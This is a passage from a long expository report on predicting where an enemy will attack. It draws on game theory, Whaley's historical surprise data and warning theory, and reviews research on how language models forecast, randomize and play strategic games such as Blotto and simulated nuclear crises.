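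One surprise by a hard route is weak evidence of bias. A second staff that always guards the valley out of habit would be surprised by the hard route 4/7 of the time if the attacker did not know about the habit, 1.4 times as often as the perfect staff. If the attacker did know, it would succeed every time, about 2.5 times as often. If the two kinds of staff were equally likely to begin with, one such surprise would raise the chance of bias to between 58 and 71 per cent. What officers said beforehand is better evidence. In equilibrium neither route has a probability near zero, so McMorris made a mistake that perfect play does not explain when he told Kimmel that the chance of a raid on Oahu was "none".

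Making the easy route more attractive makes an attack along it less likely. If a new motorway raised the attacker's gain in the valley from 10 to 20, the best defender would guard the valley 5/6 of the time and the attacker would use it only a quarter of the time. The defender would then guard the wrong route two times out of three. A staff that follows the rational-axis assumption and ranks routes by their merits alone will expect the motorway to make an attack through the valley more likely.

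The game favours the defender by assuming that its deployment is secret. Real armies dig bunkers and lay minefields, which an enemy can often see. If the attacker sees the corps before choosing, the defender's best plan is to guard the easy route and concede 6 points. The attack then comes by the hard route every time, so a defender could follow the best available plan and be wrong in every war. Keeping the deployment secret reduces the loss to 4.3 points. The game also leaves out some advantages of real defenders, who can hold reserves and may see some of the attacker's preparations before committing themselves. The 53 per cent figure depends on the invented payoffs, and would be 50 if the two routes were exactly alike.

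Generals don't decide by throwing dice, but the theory requires only that the opponent cannot predict their choice. A staff fails to meet this requirement if it decides using an argument the enemy could reconstruct, however good the argument is.

Dividing an army among several places is a Colonel Blotto game, named after an imaginary officer. In the basic version, whoever sends more force to a place wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the problem to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who in 1921 solved it for two equal sides and three equally valuable battlefields. Even in that simple case, the best strategy is to randomize the division. In the invented country, any fixed division of twelve brigades among three routes leaves at least one route with four or fewer, so a neighbour who knows the division can win there with five of its nine brigades.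 To be safe everywhere, the staff would need nine brigades on each route, or twenty-seven in all.

Games with unequal forces and three or more battlefields went unsolved until the economist Brian Roberson's breakthrough in 2006, so no general in the six cases could have looked up the answer. But John von Neumann's minimax theorem already guaranteed that any game of this kind has a best mixture, which caps the defender's losses whatever the opponent does. A defender who uses it doesn't need to know how clever the attacker is.

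### Hiding and seeking

People are bad at being unpredictable. *Fatal attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007), a study of how people reason in games where they must guess where an opponent will go, opens with a remark about the 2004 poisoning of Viktor Yushchenko, then a candidate for president of Ukraine. A commentator doubted that any government would attempt such a murder at a meeting with its own officials. But a poisoner who expected people to reason this way would have had a motive to choose such a meeting.

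These experiments began with the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the psychologist Amos Tversky and their colleagues. In *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997) gave players a row of four boxes marked A, B, A and A. One player hid a prize in a box and the other opened one box to find it. The boxes differed only in their labels and positions, so in equilibrium both players choose each box a quarter of the time, and the seeker finds the prize a quarter of the time. In some later versions, the box held a mine instead of a prize, which reversed the players' aims.

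Crawford and Iriberri pooled six versions of the game, with 624 hiders, who wanted to avoid the other player's choice, and 560 seekers, who wanted to match it. Both groups most often chose the third box, the only A not at an end of the row. About 37 per cent of hiders and 46 per cent of seekers picked it. Wolff (2019) also finds that choices cluster on this "central A", more strongly among seekers. Given the choice frequencies across all four boxes, seekers would succeed about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if both sides chose at random. Hiders would have done best to choose the last box, where only about 15 per cent of seekers looked.

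Crawford and Iriberri explain the pattern with a model called level-k, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level 0 player picks whatever stands out, such as the B or one of the ends. A level 1 hider expects this and hides at the central A. A level 2 seeker expects that and looks there. The model fits the pooled data well, but it rests on an assumption about what stands out. In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure what players found conspicuous, and the model failed when he used those measurements in place of the assumption.

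Wolff (2017) asked people which option they would pick in a lottery and found that these "lucky numbers" predicted their choices in strategic games better than existing models did. Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo-Arjona and Robert Sugden (2014) argued that the level-k explanation does not carry over to other games, and Crawford (2018) replied to them in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*. These researchers agree that people's choices bunch together but disagree about why.

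Repeated play does not remove these errors. In *Hide and Seek in Arizona*, people played a simple game of this kind many times in a laboratory. Their play departed from equilibrium in three ways: it differed by role, it differed between two versions of the game, and each player's choices tended to resemble the previous ones more than random choices would. An opponent could exploit this last habit by expecting a player to repeat earlier choices. Stalin expected Hitler to do so in 1942, but Hitler had changed his aims.

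These results are evidence of a different bias from the one military historians describe. A defender corresponds to the seeker, since both want to be where the opponent is. In the laboratory, seekers did better than chance, and hiders, who correspond to attackers, were predictable because they avoided the conspicuous boxes. Wartime staffs have more often watched the conspicuous place and missed the other one. One likely reason is that the boxes were worth the same, so a seeker lost nothing by ignoring the B, whereas a general who leaves the best road to the capital open in order to watch the hills may lose the capital.

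### Guards for a perfectly rational attacker

Milind Tambe, a computer scientist then at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues studied the same problem from the defender's side. From 2007 their software helped police at Los Angeles International Airport choose random times and places for checkpoints and dog patrols. The researchers modelled the problem as a security game, in which the defender first sets the probability of guarding each target, and the attacker watches for a while before picking one. The early software assumed that the attacker would always pick the target with the highest expected gain.

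The best plan against a perfectly rational attacker can do badly against an ordinary one. For example, a defender has one guard and two targets, a fuel depot and an office. An attacker gains 4 points from hitting either target if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise, but the defender loses 10 points if the depot is hit and only 2 if the office is. If the guard is at the depot 51 per cent of the time, a perfectly rational attacker always chooses the office, and the defender loses about 1 point on average. But a person who cannot tell 51 per cent from 49 may choose the depot half the time, which raises the average loss to about 3. Guarding the depot five days out of six would keep the average loss to about 1.7 whichever target the attacker chose.

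Random guarding in the two-route game avoids this weakness because the game is zero-sum, so the minimax guarantee holds even against foolish attackers. The weakness appears when the two sides value targets differently, as they do to some degree in most wars. The invented neighbour, for example, wanted a monastery and not the capital.

For *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (2010), James Pita, Tambe and colleagues had 218 people play 2,960 games as attackers, in a setting based on the airport, with eight doors and three guards. They compared six ways of placing the guards, under four conditions that differed in how much the players could learn about the guards' habits. The best method assumed that players might choose any door nearly as good as the best one, and that players who knew little about the guards would think the doors more equally protected than they were. It earned the defender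 significantly more than methods that assumed perfect play.

Rong Yang, Tambe and colleagues then added a model of human error to the calculation in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011). In their model, called quantal response, the chance that a person chooses a target is proportional to *e*^(λ*U*), where *U* is the expected gain from the target and λ measures how precisely the person chooses. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches perfect rationality. Better targets attract more attacks, but poor ones still attract some. Guards placed this way did better against people than guards placed by the earlier methods.

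The largest of these tests, in Thanh Nguyen, Tambe and colleagues' *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), had 547 people play 11,102 games. Their model assumed that attackers give their own weights to the chance of meeting a guard, the prize and the penalty. The security and intelligence experts among the players played more rationally than workers recruited online, but a defence built on the model of human error still did better against them than one built for a perfectly rational attacker.

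These experiments measure how much a defender loses by assuming a perfect attacker, as Allied intelligence officers did in 1944 when they asked what a competent German field marshal would do. They do not show how well human staffs choose where to put troops, because the people in them played attackers and the defenders were computer programs. The stakes were also tiny, and each player chose alone, whereas many people usually work on an offensive before it starts. Other researchers have since had language models play similar games.

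### Whaley's battles

Laboratory games cannot show how often real armies misjudge the place of an attack. The best-known attempt to count is by the American researcher Barton Whaley. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, compiled 168 military operations from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968, including Pearl Harbor, both German offensives against the Soviet Union, the Ardennes and Inchon. He sorted surprises by what the victim had got wrong, and a single attack could fall under several headings:

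| What the victim got wrong | Strategic surprises (63) | Tactical surprises (45) | All (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 47 | 31 | 78 (72%) |
| Time | 46 | 25 | 71 (66%) |
| Strength | 38 | 24 | 62 (57%) |
| Intention (whether there would be an attack at all) | 29 | 7 | 36 (33%) |
| Style (weapons and tactics) | 16 | 12 | 28 (26%) |

Place was the most common error in both groups, though among the strategic surprises, victims misjudged it in only one more case than they misjudged the time. Those who misjudged the place had usually misjudged the time or the strength as well, and only 16 of the 108 victims made just one kind of error. This fits the Ardennes, where the Allied staffs expected a smaller attack that would come later and farther north.

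Whaley also counted how many places the attacker had threatened, including by feints and diversionary attacks. When the attacker threatened one place, 26 of 49 victims were to some degree surprised about the place. (The match with the 26/49 in the two-route game is a coincidence.) With two places, 22 of 30 were surprised, with three or four, 22 of 26, and with five or more, all seven. Whaley explained that a defender who sees two equally likely targets has an even chance of guessing right, and one who sees three has a one-in-three chance. The step from one target to two matters most, and each further target takes the attacker as much effort to simulate but adds less.

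The arithmetic cannot explain why some victims who faced a single threat still got the place wrong. Their preconceptions may have misled them, or the attacker may have hidden its preparations well, and Whaley's counts do not distinguish between these explanations. Secrecy alone seems rarely to have caused surprise, since Whaley attributed at most four of 61 strategic surprises mainly to it.

He thought an attacker should do more than create doubt and should try to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985), a thesis by an American officer who re-analysed Whaley's data, illustrates the difference with a duel. Blue and Red must each see the other before firing, and Blue sets up a dummy of itself. If the dummy looks exactly like Blue, Red picks the wrong target half the time. If it looks more convincing than Blue, Red shoots at it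 first and loses. Red can wait until it is close enough to tell them apart, but then Blue may fire first. A more convincing dummy makes a defender guess right less than half the time, which a defender choosing at random would avoid.

In Whaley's data, 49 of the 60 strategic surprises he tabulated involved deception. He concluded that deception explained most surprises, and that Wohlstetter's account, in which noise hides the signals, applied to few. If he is right, the attacker's skill explains much of what would otherwise be blamed on the victim's thinking. But his method favoured this result. He later wrote that whenever a source reported surprise, he had made it a rule to look closely for deception, which made him more likely to find it in surprises than in other battles.

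### What the counts leave out

Whaley warned that his battles were not a statistical sample. He tried to include every strategic surprise or deception in the sixteen wars, but he selected the tactical examples and the 53 battles without surprise or deception, choosing those 53 to give the sharpest contrast. He therefore used only totals and percentages, and cautioned readers against applying them to battles he had not studied.

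Of the defenders who were surprised, 72 per cent were wrong about the place. Estimating the chance that any defender will be wrong would require counting the errors across all attacks, including the many in which the defender was waiting in the right place. Dividing the 78 errors of place by all 168 operations does not give that chance, because Whaley decided how many battles without surprise to include. The result, 46 per cent, is close to the 53 per cent of the two-route game, but it would have been much lower if he had included twice as many such battles.

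The same problem affects Whaley's most striking results. Of 59 battles that began without surprise, 35 ended in defeat for the attacker and only one went well above expectations. Of the 50 in which the victim was wrong on at least three counts, one ended in defeat for the attacker and 17 went well above expectations. Surprise surely helps, but some of this gap may reflect his choice of battles for contrast. He also conceded that generals who think deceptively might have other qualities that win battles.

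Pearl Harbor and the Ardennes are famous because the defenders were surprised, so anyone who studies only famous surprises will find errors in every case. Stalin guarded the wrong sector in 1941 and 1942. In 1943 his command correctly expected the Germans to attack the salient around Kursk and reinforced it with mines, guns and reserves, although it seems to have expected the heavier attack from the north when it came from the south. Books about surprise have little reason to discuss Kursk at length. If Kursk counts as a success, Stalin misjudged two of the three German summer offensives. A perfect player of the two-route game would guess wrong at least twice in three tries about 55 per cent of the time.

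That comparison does not clear Stalin of poor judgement, though his score alone would not prove it. He had more than two sectors to watch, and his dismissal of the Reichel papers is separate evidence that he judged poorly.

### More sensitive warning, more false alarms

Betts doubted that better warning would help as much as reformers hoped, even though it seems the obvious remedy when a defender cannot predict the attacker's choice from first principles. Making a warning system more sensitive, so that weaker signs set off an alarm, lowers the risk of missing an attack but produces more false alarms. After enough of them, the people who receive the warnings stop responding, which leaves the system less sensitive than its designers intended.

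Suppose an enemy attacks in one week out of two hundred, and an intelligence service raises the alarm in 80 per cent of the weeks when an attack is coming and in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. It will raise about ten false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 13 will be genuine. The government then lowers the threshold for raising the alarm, which increases these rates to 95 per cent and 15 per cent. Now there are about thirty false alarms, and only one alarm in 32 is genuine. If commanders acted on every alarm before the change but act on only half of them now, the chance that an attack meets a prepared defence falls from 80 per cent to 47.5 per cent.

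Whaley's data offer some support. False alerts preceded 17 of 102 surprises, but only three of 61 operations that did not surprise the victim. In at least five of the 17, some of the warnings were correct when agents sent them, but the attacker then postponed the attack. One of those agents was Richard Sorge, the Soviet spy in Tokyo, whose credibility had suffered before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The comparison is rough, because historians search for missed warnings more thoroughly after a surprise than after an ordinary battle.

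Betts's dilemma applies to a service with a fixed amount of information that can only choose how readily to sound the alarm. Better information can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, as American codebreaking did before Midway. Levite disagrees with the school that treats surprise as inherent in international life, largely over how often a defender can get information that good. Sounding the alarm more readily helps least with judging an attack's direction. A false alarm about the date tires a garrison, but one about the place may send brigades away from the real target, and an attacker can cause such an alarm on purpose.

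Betts also held that most major failures of warning come from the psychology of leaders, who often receive a correct estimate and dismiss it. In his view, analysts' failure to find the relevant facts matters less. He thought the usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis, a devil's advocate or sanctions for analysts who are wrong, were either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or likely to create new problems while solving old ones. The devil's advocate who went unheeded in Israel in September 2023 is a later example.

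Whaley found ten cases in which a defender obtained detailed documents about the attacker's plans. Five sets were forgeries or plants, and the victims believed all of them. The other five were genuine papers that the attacker had lost, and the victims dismissed four. Whaley counted the plans for the German summer offensive of 1942 as the one genuine set that the defender accepted, but Stalin dismissed those too, so the victims may have dismissed all five. A defender who believed every document or tossed a coin each time would have been right about half the time.

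Selection again weakens this apparently strong evidence that defenders do worse than chance. Whaley took the ten cases from operations that involved surprise or deception. When a defender correctly trusts a lost plan or sees through a forgery, there may be no surprise to record, so the case is less likely to reach such a list. Forgers also pick stories that suit what the defender already believes, so the planted papers were likely to look convincing.

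A commander can act on a warning without believing it. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* in an attack is worth taking whenever the chance of attack exceeds *C*/*L*. Under the more sensitive system above, the chance of attack after an alarm is only three per cent. That justifies a precaution costing a fiftieth of the loss it would prevent, but not one costing a tenth. By this rule, an officer in Hawaii who thought a raid very unlikely should still have dispersed his fighters, but could have refused the daily search.

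## How language models predict an opponent's choice

A military staff that distrusts its own assessment of the enemy could ask a language model, an AI system trained on text, where the enemy will attack. The answer will help only if the model predicts other people's choices better than the staff does, or at least makes different mistakes. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly with gambles, simple games and invented crises. Much of the evidence comes from models released in 2024, which newer models have since surpassed.

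### Predicting which gamble people will take

A gamble's expected value is what it would pay on average over many plays. A 60 per cent chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $60. Someone who cares only about the average should prefer it to a certain $50, but many people take the $50.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict choices like this one. They used 9,831 problems from a larger collection, each answered by at least 15 people, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, all in versions from the first half of 2024. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, which means it predicted that people would nearly always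 choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.61 with what people chose.

The more capable models in the study generally assumed more rationality, from 0.57 for the smaller Llama to 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. Models that answered without reasoning first assumed less, but this seemed to come from errors, such as GPT-4 Turbo sometimes ignoring the probabilities.

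Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 could come from the form of the answers, since a model that names one gamble per problem cannot reproduce a 60–40 split among people. But the researchers also asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble, and the predictions were only slightly less rational. When they then asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

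GPT-4o scored the gambles and predicted that people would choose the highest-scoring one, much as a staff making the rational-axis assumption ranks the routes and expects an attack along the best one. But the gambles did not involve an opponent, so their value stayed the same whatever the model predicted. The experiment therefore cannot show whether models would also overlook how their own brigades affect the attacker's best route, as the invented staff did.

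Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what people want from what they choose. They gave the models 47 observed choices from an earlier psychology experiment, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with human participants' inferences. Psychologists already knew that people interpret others as more rational than they are, and the models seem to do the same. A military staff that checks its reading of an enemy's past moves against such a model will therefore tend to find agreement, which is little evidence that the reading is right. Allied intelligence officers in 1944 concluded that a careful German commander would save his tanks for the Rhine, and GPT-4o might well have concluded the same.

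Language models don't always choose rationally themselves. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to four families of models from 2023 and 2024. On questions about beliefs, where probability theory gives a right answer, larger and newer models did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while its predecessor answered only two. On questions about preferences, such as whether to take a sure gain or a gamble, larger and newer models answered less rationally and more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four questions out of six, and the older Claude 2 to one. Telling the models to think like a rational investor made their answers modestly more rational. The study tested the models' own choices, not their predictions of other people's, so a model may choose like a person in some settings and still expect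 other people to choose rationally.

One test of language models is relevant to the habit of expecting an enemy to repeat itself. The models saw a random series of numbers and forecast the next ones. Smaller models, like people, expected recent values to persist for longer than they did, while larger models judged this about right. A large model might therefore have been less inclined than Stalin to assume that the Germans would head for Moscow again in 1942, although forecasting a random series is very different from forecasting Hitler's decisions.

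In another comparison, the models' errors looked more like the discounting of risky approaches. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one test, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on the colour. The models, which included o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, bet on the more common colour almost every time, and three of the five earned more than people did. But a mathematical model fitted to the bets indicated that all five language models treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were, and did so more than people. An adviser with this habit would treat a one-in-ten chance of an attack through the hills as smaller than it was. The test may understate the harm, because an attacker gains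 from being underrated and the test had no opponent.

### Guessing what others will guess

In the game that game theorists call a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50, so the best pick is 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the equilibrium.

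*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews experiments on models and people in games. It found that when players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, models pick numbers closer to the equilibrium of zero than the people in the original experiments did. In several other games, it found that models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution than people. A number close to zero is a poor choice against real people, because if their guesses average 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who picks 0 has overestimated how far they reason.

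The economist Alekseenko and colleagues found in 2025 that models also missed a simple solution when the contest had only two players. The lower number always wins in that case, so a player who picks zero can never lose.

People in turn expect models to be rational. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had the same participants play beauty contests against people and against language models. Participants chose significantly lower numbers against the models, and those who reasoned best about strategy were the most likely to adjust. An attacker who learned that a staff relied on a language model might likewise expect the staff to guard the route that scores best, and take another one.

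### Hiding from an opponent who knows the odds

A defender also has to keep its own deployment hard to predict, which people do badly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tested whether language models do better.

They compared versions of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people like, which produces the instruction-tuned models that most people use. In one experiment the model repeatedly hid in one of several places, and a simple program looked for it in one place per round. The program could read the probability that the model gave each place, and it always looked in the likeliest one. A model that chose evenly would still have escaped about six times in seven. The score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage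 lost:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +33.8 | +51.0 |
| Supervised tuning only (an open recipe called Tulu) | −18.2 | +6.2 |
| Meta's own instruction tuning | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Even random choice | +71.4 | +71.4 |

The program found the larger instruction-tuned model in 69 per cent of rounds and the base model in 24.5 per cent. The tuned versions were also worse at rock-paper-scissors, where they were more predictable after winning or drawing a round than after losing one.

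The program was a tougher opponent than most real ones, because it had the exact odds behind each decision, which an enemy rarely sees. Against an opponent who could only watch past rounds, the tuned models would probably have scored better. But an attacker who knew which model a staff used could buy access to it, describe the same map and ask the same question many times. If the model put the corps in the valley in nine answers out of ten, the attacker would have roughly the information the program had.

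*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) helps explain why the tuned models play this way. When asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 per cent of cases. When 42 was ruled out, it answered 37 more than half the time. Told to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30, it always answered A. Five other families of models also favoured particular numbers, and in one family whose training stages are public, the problem grew worse at every stage of tuning.

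GPT-4o could still state the odds accurately, even though its choices did not follow them. When the researchers asked for a list of probabilities in one answer, the mean error over five tasks fell from 0.52 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The error fell less on 100 survey questions for which they knew how Americans had answered, from 0.46 when the model played one respondent at a time to 0.22 when it gave the whole distribution.

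These results matter for anyone who asks a model the same question repeatedly and counts the answers. If a military staff asks GPT-4o a hundred times where the neighbour will attack and it answers "the valley" 98 times, those answers may reflect only the model's tendency to choose the valley, and they do not establish a 98 per cent probability of attack there.

A staff can ask a model for the probabilities directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such prompt, called verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with a probability for each and then draws one at random. This brings out less likely answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. If asked for five possible axes of attack with their odds, a model might include the two poor roads through the hills. Jang and colleagues found this technique about as accurate as their own on the survey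 questions, but there it was predicting the answers of a large public. An enemy general decides once, and nobody has a survey of his intentions to compare with the model's odds. The technique could lead a staff to consider the hills, but the staff would still have to work out how many brigades to put there.

To choose its own deployment, a staff could ask a model to work out the odds for each option and then use an ordinary random-number generator to pick one. This would remove the weakness that West and Potts measured, as long as the odds were right and the staff followed the result.

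### A Colonel Blotto tournament

The Colonel Blotto game is closer to a general's problem than hide-and-seek is. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of a version presented as an election. Each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The player with more trips to a state won it, and the player with more states won the match. Every entry played every other entry once. In the third tournament, 207 people with valid entries faced 207 entries from 26 language models, most of them released in 2025.

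People took all of the top ten places in each of the three tournaments, though the first had no models in it. The most successful entry sent 21, 21, 17, 13 and 13 trips to five states and between 3 and 5 to each of the others. It won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the third. This strategy uses few trips on the states it gives up but still wins any of them that an opponent leaves empty.

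The models tended to use the same numbers. In the third tournament, 84.8 per cent of the figures in their entries ended in 0, 1 or 2, and 42.9 per cent ended in 1, compared with 18.5 per cent for people. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models favour 11, the nearest whole number to an equal share of 100 trips among nine states. An opponent who expects 11 everywhere can win eight states by sending 12 trips to each and four to the ninth. About 27 per cent of the models' entries, including the nearly equal split, had exactly one state above 11, compared with 7 per cent of people's.

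The top-ten tables make the models look weaker than they were. In the third tournament the best possible score was 413, and the winner scored 357. The published averages imply that the average human entry scored about 238. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 averaged 290 and GPT-5 averaged 277, so their entries usually did better than a typical person's. Smaller and older models lowered the models' overall average to about 175. A top-ten list also favours variety, and the 207 people each submitted their own strategy, while each model entered about eight times with similar strategies. A commander choosing one adviser might therefore prefer GPT-5 to a randomly chosen volunteer, but an opponent would find GPT-5's plan easier to anticipate than one from the best human players.

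Neither side adapted much. People changed their strategies little when models joined the pool, which suggests they were responding to the rules of the game rather than to a particular opponent. Each player submitted a plan without any information about the others, so the tournament does not measure how well a model would use the intelligence reports a real staff would have.

### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

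In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games with more than 300 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of its rival, forecast the rival's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal.

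Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models were given descriptions of the actions but not their scores. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Forecasts that were too low missed by an average of between 135 and 179 points. GPT-5.2 usually predicted milder actions than its rivals took, and Gemini predicted harsher ones.

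The worst forecasting errors came in games with a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost all four it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight because it escalated sharply as time ran out. Its rivals had based their forecasts on its earlier restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh turn of twelve. It took GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled threats as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Israeli officers had interpreted Hamas's restraint before October 2023 in a similar way.

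In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real strike, yet it forecast only a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. GPT-5.2 had chosen only a final nuclear warning. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more drastic one to represent accidents, and it did so here. Gemini's forecast was therefore close to GPT-5.2's choice, which weakens Payne's reading of the game as a failure to act on a danger the model had identified.

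Payne also found occasional cases of what he calls projection, which closely resembles mirror-imaging. Claude often deliberately went further than it had announced. At low stakes its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle of the scale 70 per cent of its actions were harsher. GPT-5.2, which mostly did what it had announced, attributed the mismatch to Claude's poor judgement of itself. It mistook deliberate deception for an error that it would itself have tried to avoid.

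Language models did less well in earlier wargames. Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and could not properly account for differences between opponents. Payne's newer models did distinguish their opponents, and described them quite accurately when there was no deadline. They also played longer games, and either difference could explain the improvement.

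The opponents in Payne's games were also language models, which makes his study relevant to a defender facing a rogue AI system. Models did not automatically understand each other, even in the three games where a model played a copy of itself. But there were few games, and each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the deadlines' effect from the rest of the scenario. The models forecast how far a rival would escalate, but they did not have to predict which border a conventional offensive would cross.

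### Forecasting skill and shared errors

Forecasting questions about world events are a broader test, because nobody designed their answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet 568 yes-or-no questions, since settled, from the forecasting website Metaculus. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, and the combined forecast of the website's users scored 0.084.

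The models' training data may have included some of the answers, so Spiro removed the questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, which left 414. The models' scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, close to the score for blind guessing, while the crowd scored 0.100. This correction probably removes too much, since it also discards easy questions that the models got right without having seen the answers. The models worked from the question and a short background text, whereas the website's users could follow the news.

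Other results favour the models more. Spiro cites Halawi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that systems that could search for information approached human accuracy. In Metaculus's 2024 and 2025 tournaments, AI systems improved steadily but stayed behind the best human forecasters. Models released since then may have closed more of the gap, and GPT-4o's performance is not a good guide to theirs. A military staff would also give its model far more information than Spiro did.

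All three of Spiro's models overstated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. In a warning service, this would produce the false alarms that Betts worried about. It also doesn't fit easily with the idea that models discount unlikely events, but models were told the odds in the gambling tests and had to estimate them on Metaculus.

Spiro found that the models mostly made the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If forecasters make errors of equal size that are as often too high as too low, averaging *k* forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* leaves *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of a single forecaster's squared error. Averaging would therefore cut the squared error to 47 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2, but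 only to about 85 per cent for the three models.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro compared every forecast with the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors by a different measure, in the answers of more than 300 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

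*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models, in which those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but it was often outvoted. A panel of models advising a military staff might likewise outvote its one correct member, much as senior Israeli officers dismissed V's warnings in 2023.

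Spiro thinks that models inherited their errors from people. Across five broad subjects, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of Metaculus users before ChatGPT appeared. Five subjects are too few to settle the point, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. If he is right, an analyst who asks a model for a second opinion will often get back their own first guess.

### Models fitted to human choices

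The over-rational predictions are not a fixed property of language models. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz and colleagues further trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also generalised to new cover stories, altered tasks and some entirely new kinds of experiment. A defender could presumably train a model in a similar way on the choices of people playing attackers, such as those in Tambe's security games.

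A later paper, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), reports on fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, trained on parts of the same data. The larger models predicted people no better than the smaller ones on tasks like those in the data, but they did better on tasks the data did not cover. An enemy's choice of where to attack is one of those uncovered tasks, so a large model might still be worth using.

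Critics dispute what Centaur's success means. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging such a model requires a close look at the data behind it. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that a model can match people's choices by picking up regularities without identifying why people made those choices, and may then give a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with the choice. Different motives can produce the same pattern of choices, so a good match does not show which motive produced them.

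This objection matters even to a commander who only wants to know where the attack will fall, because knowing the attacker's reasons helps a forecast hold when circumstances change. A model that had learned only the pattern of 1941 would have wrongly forecast another attack on Moscow in 1942, as Stalin did. Centaur's data also came from laboratory volunteers with little to lose, while a head of state choosing where to attack may be risking his own survival.

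### What the experiments have not tested

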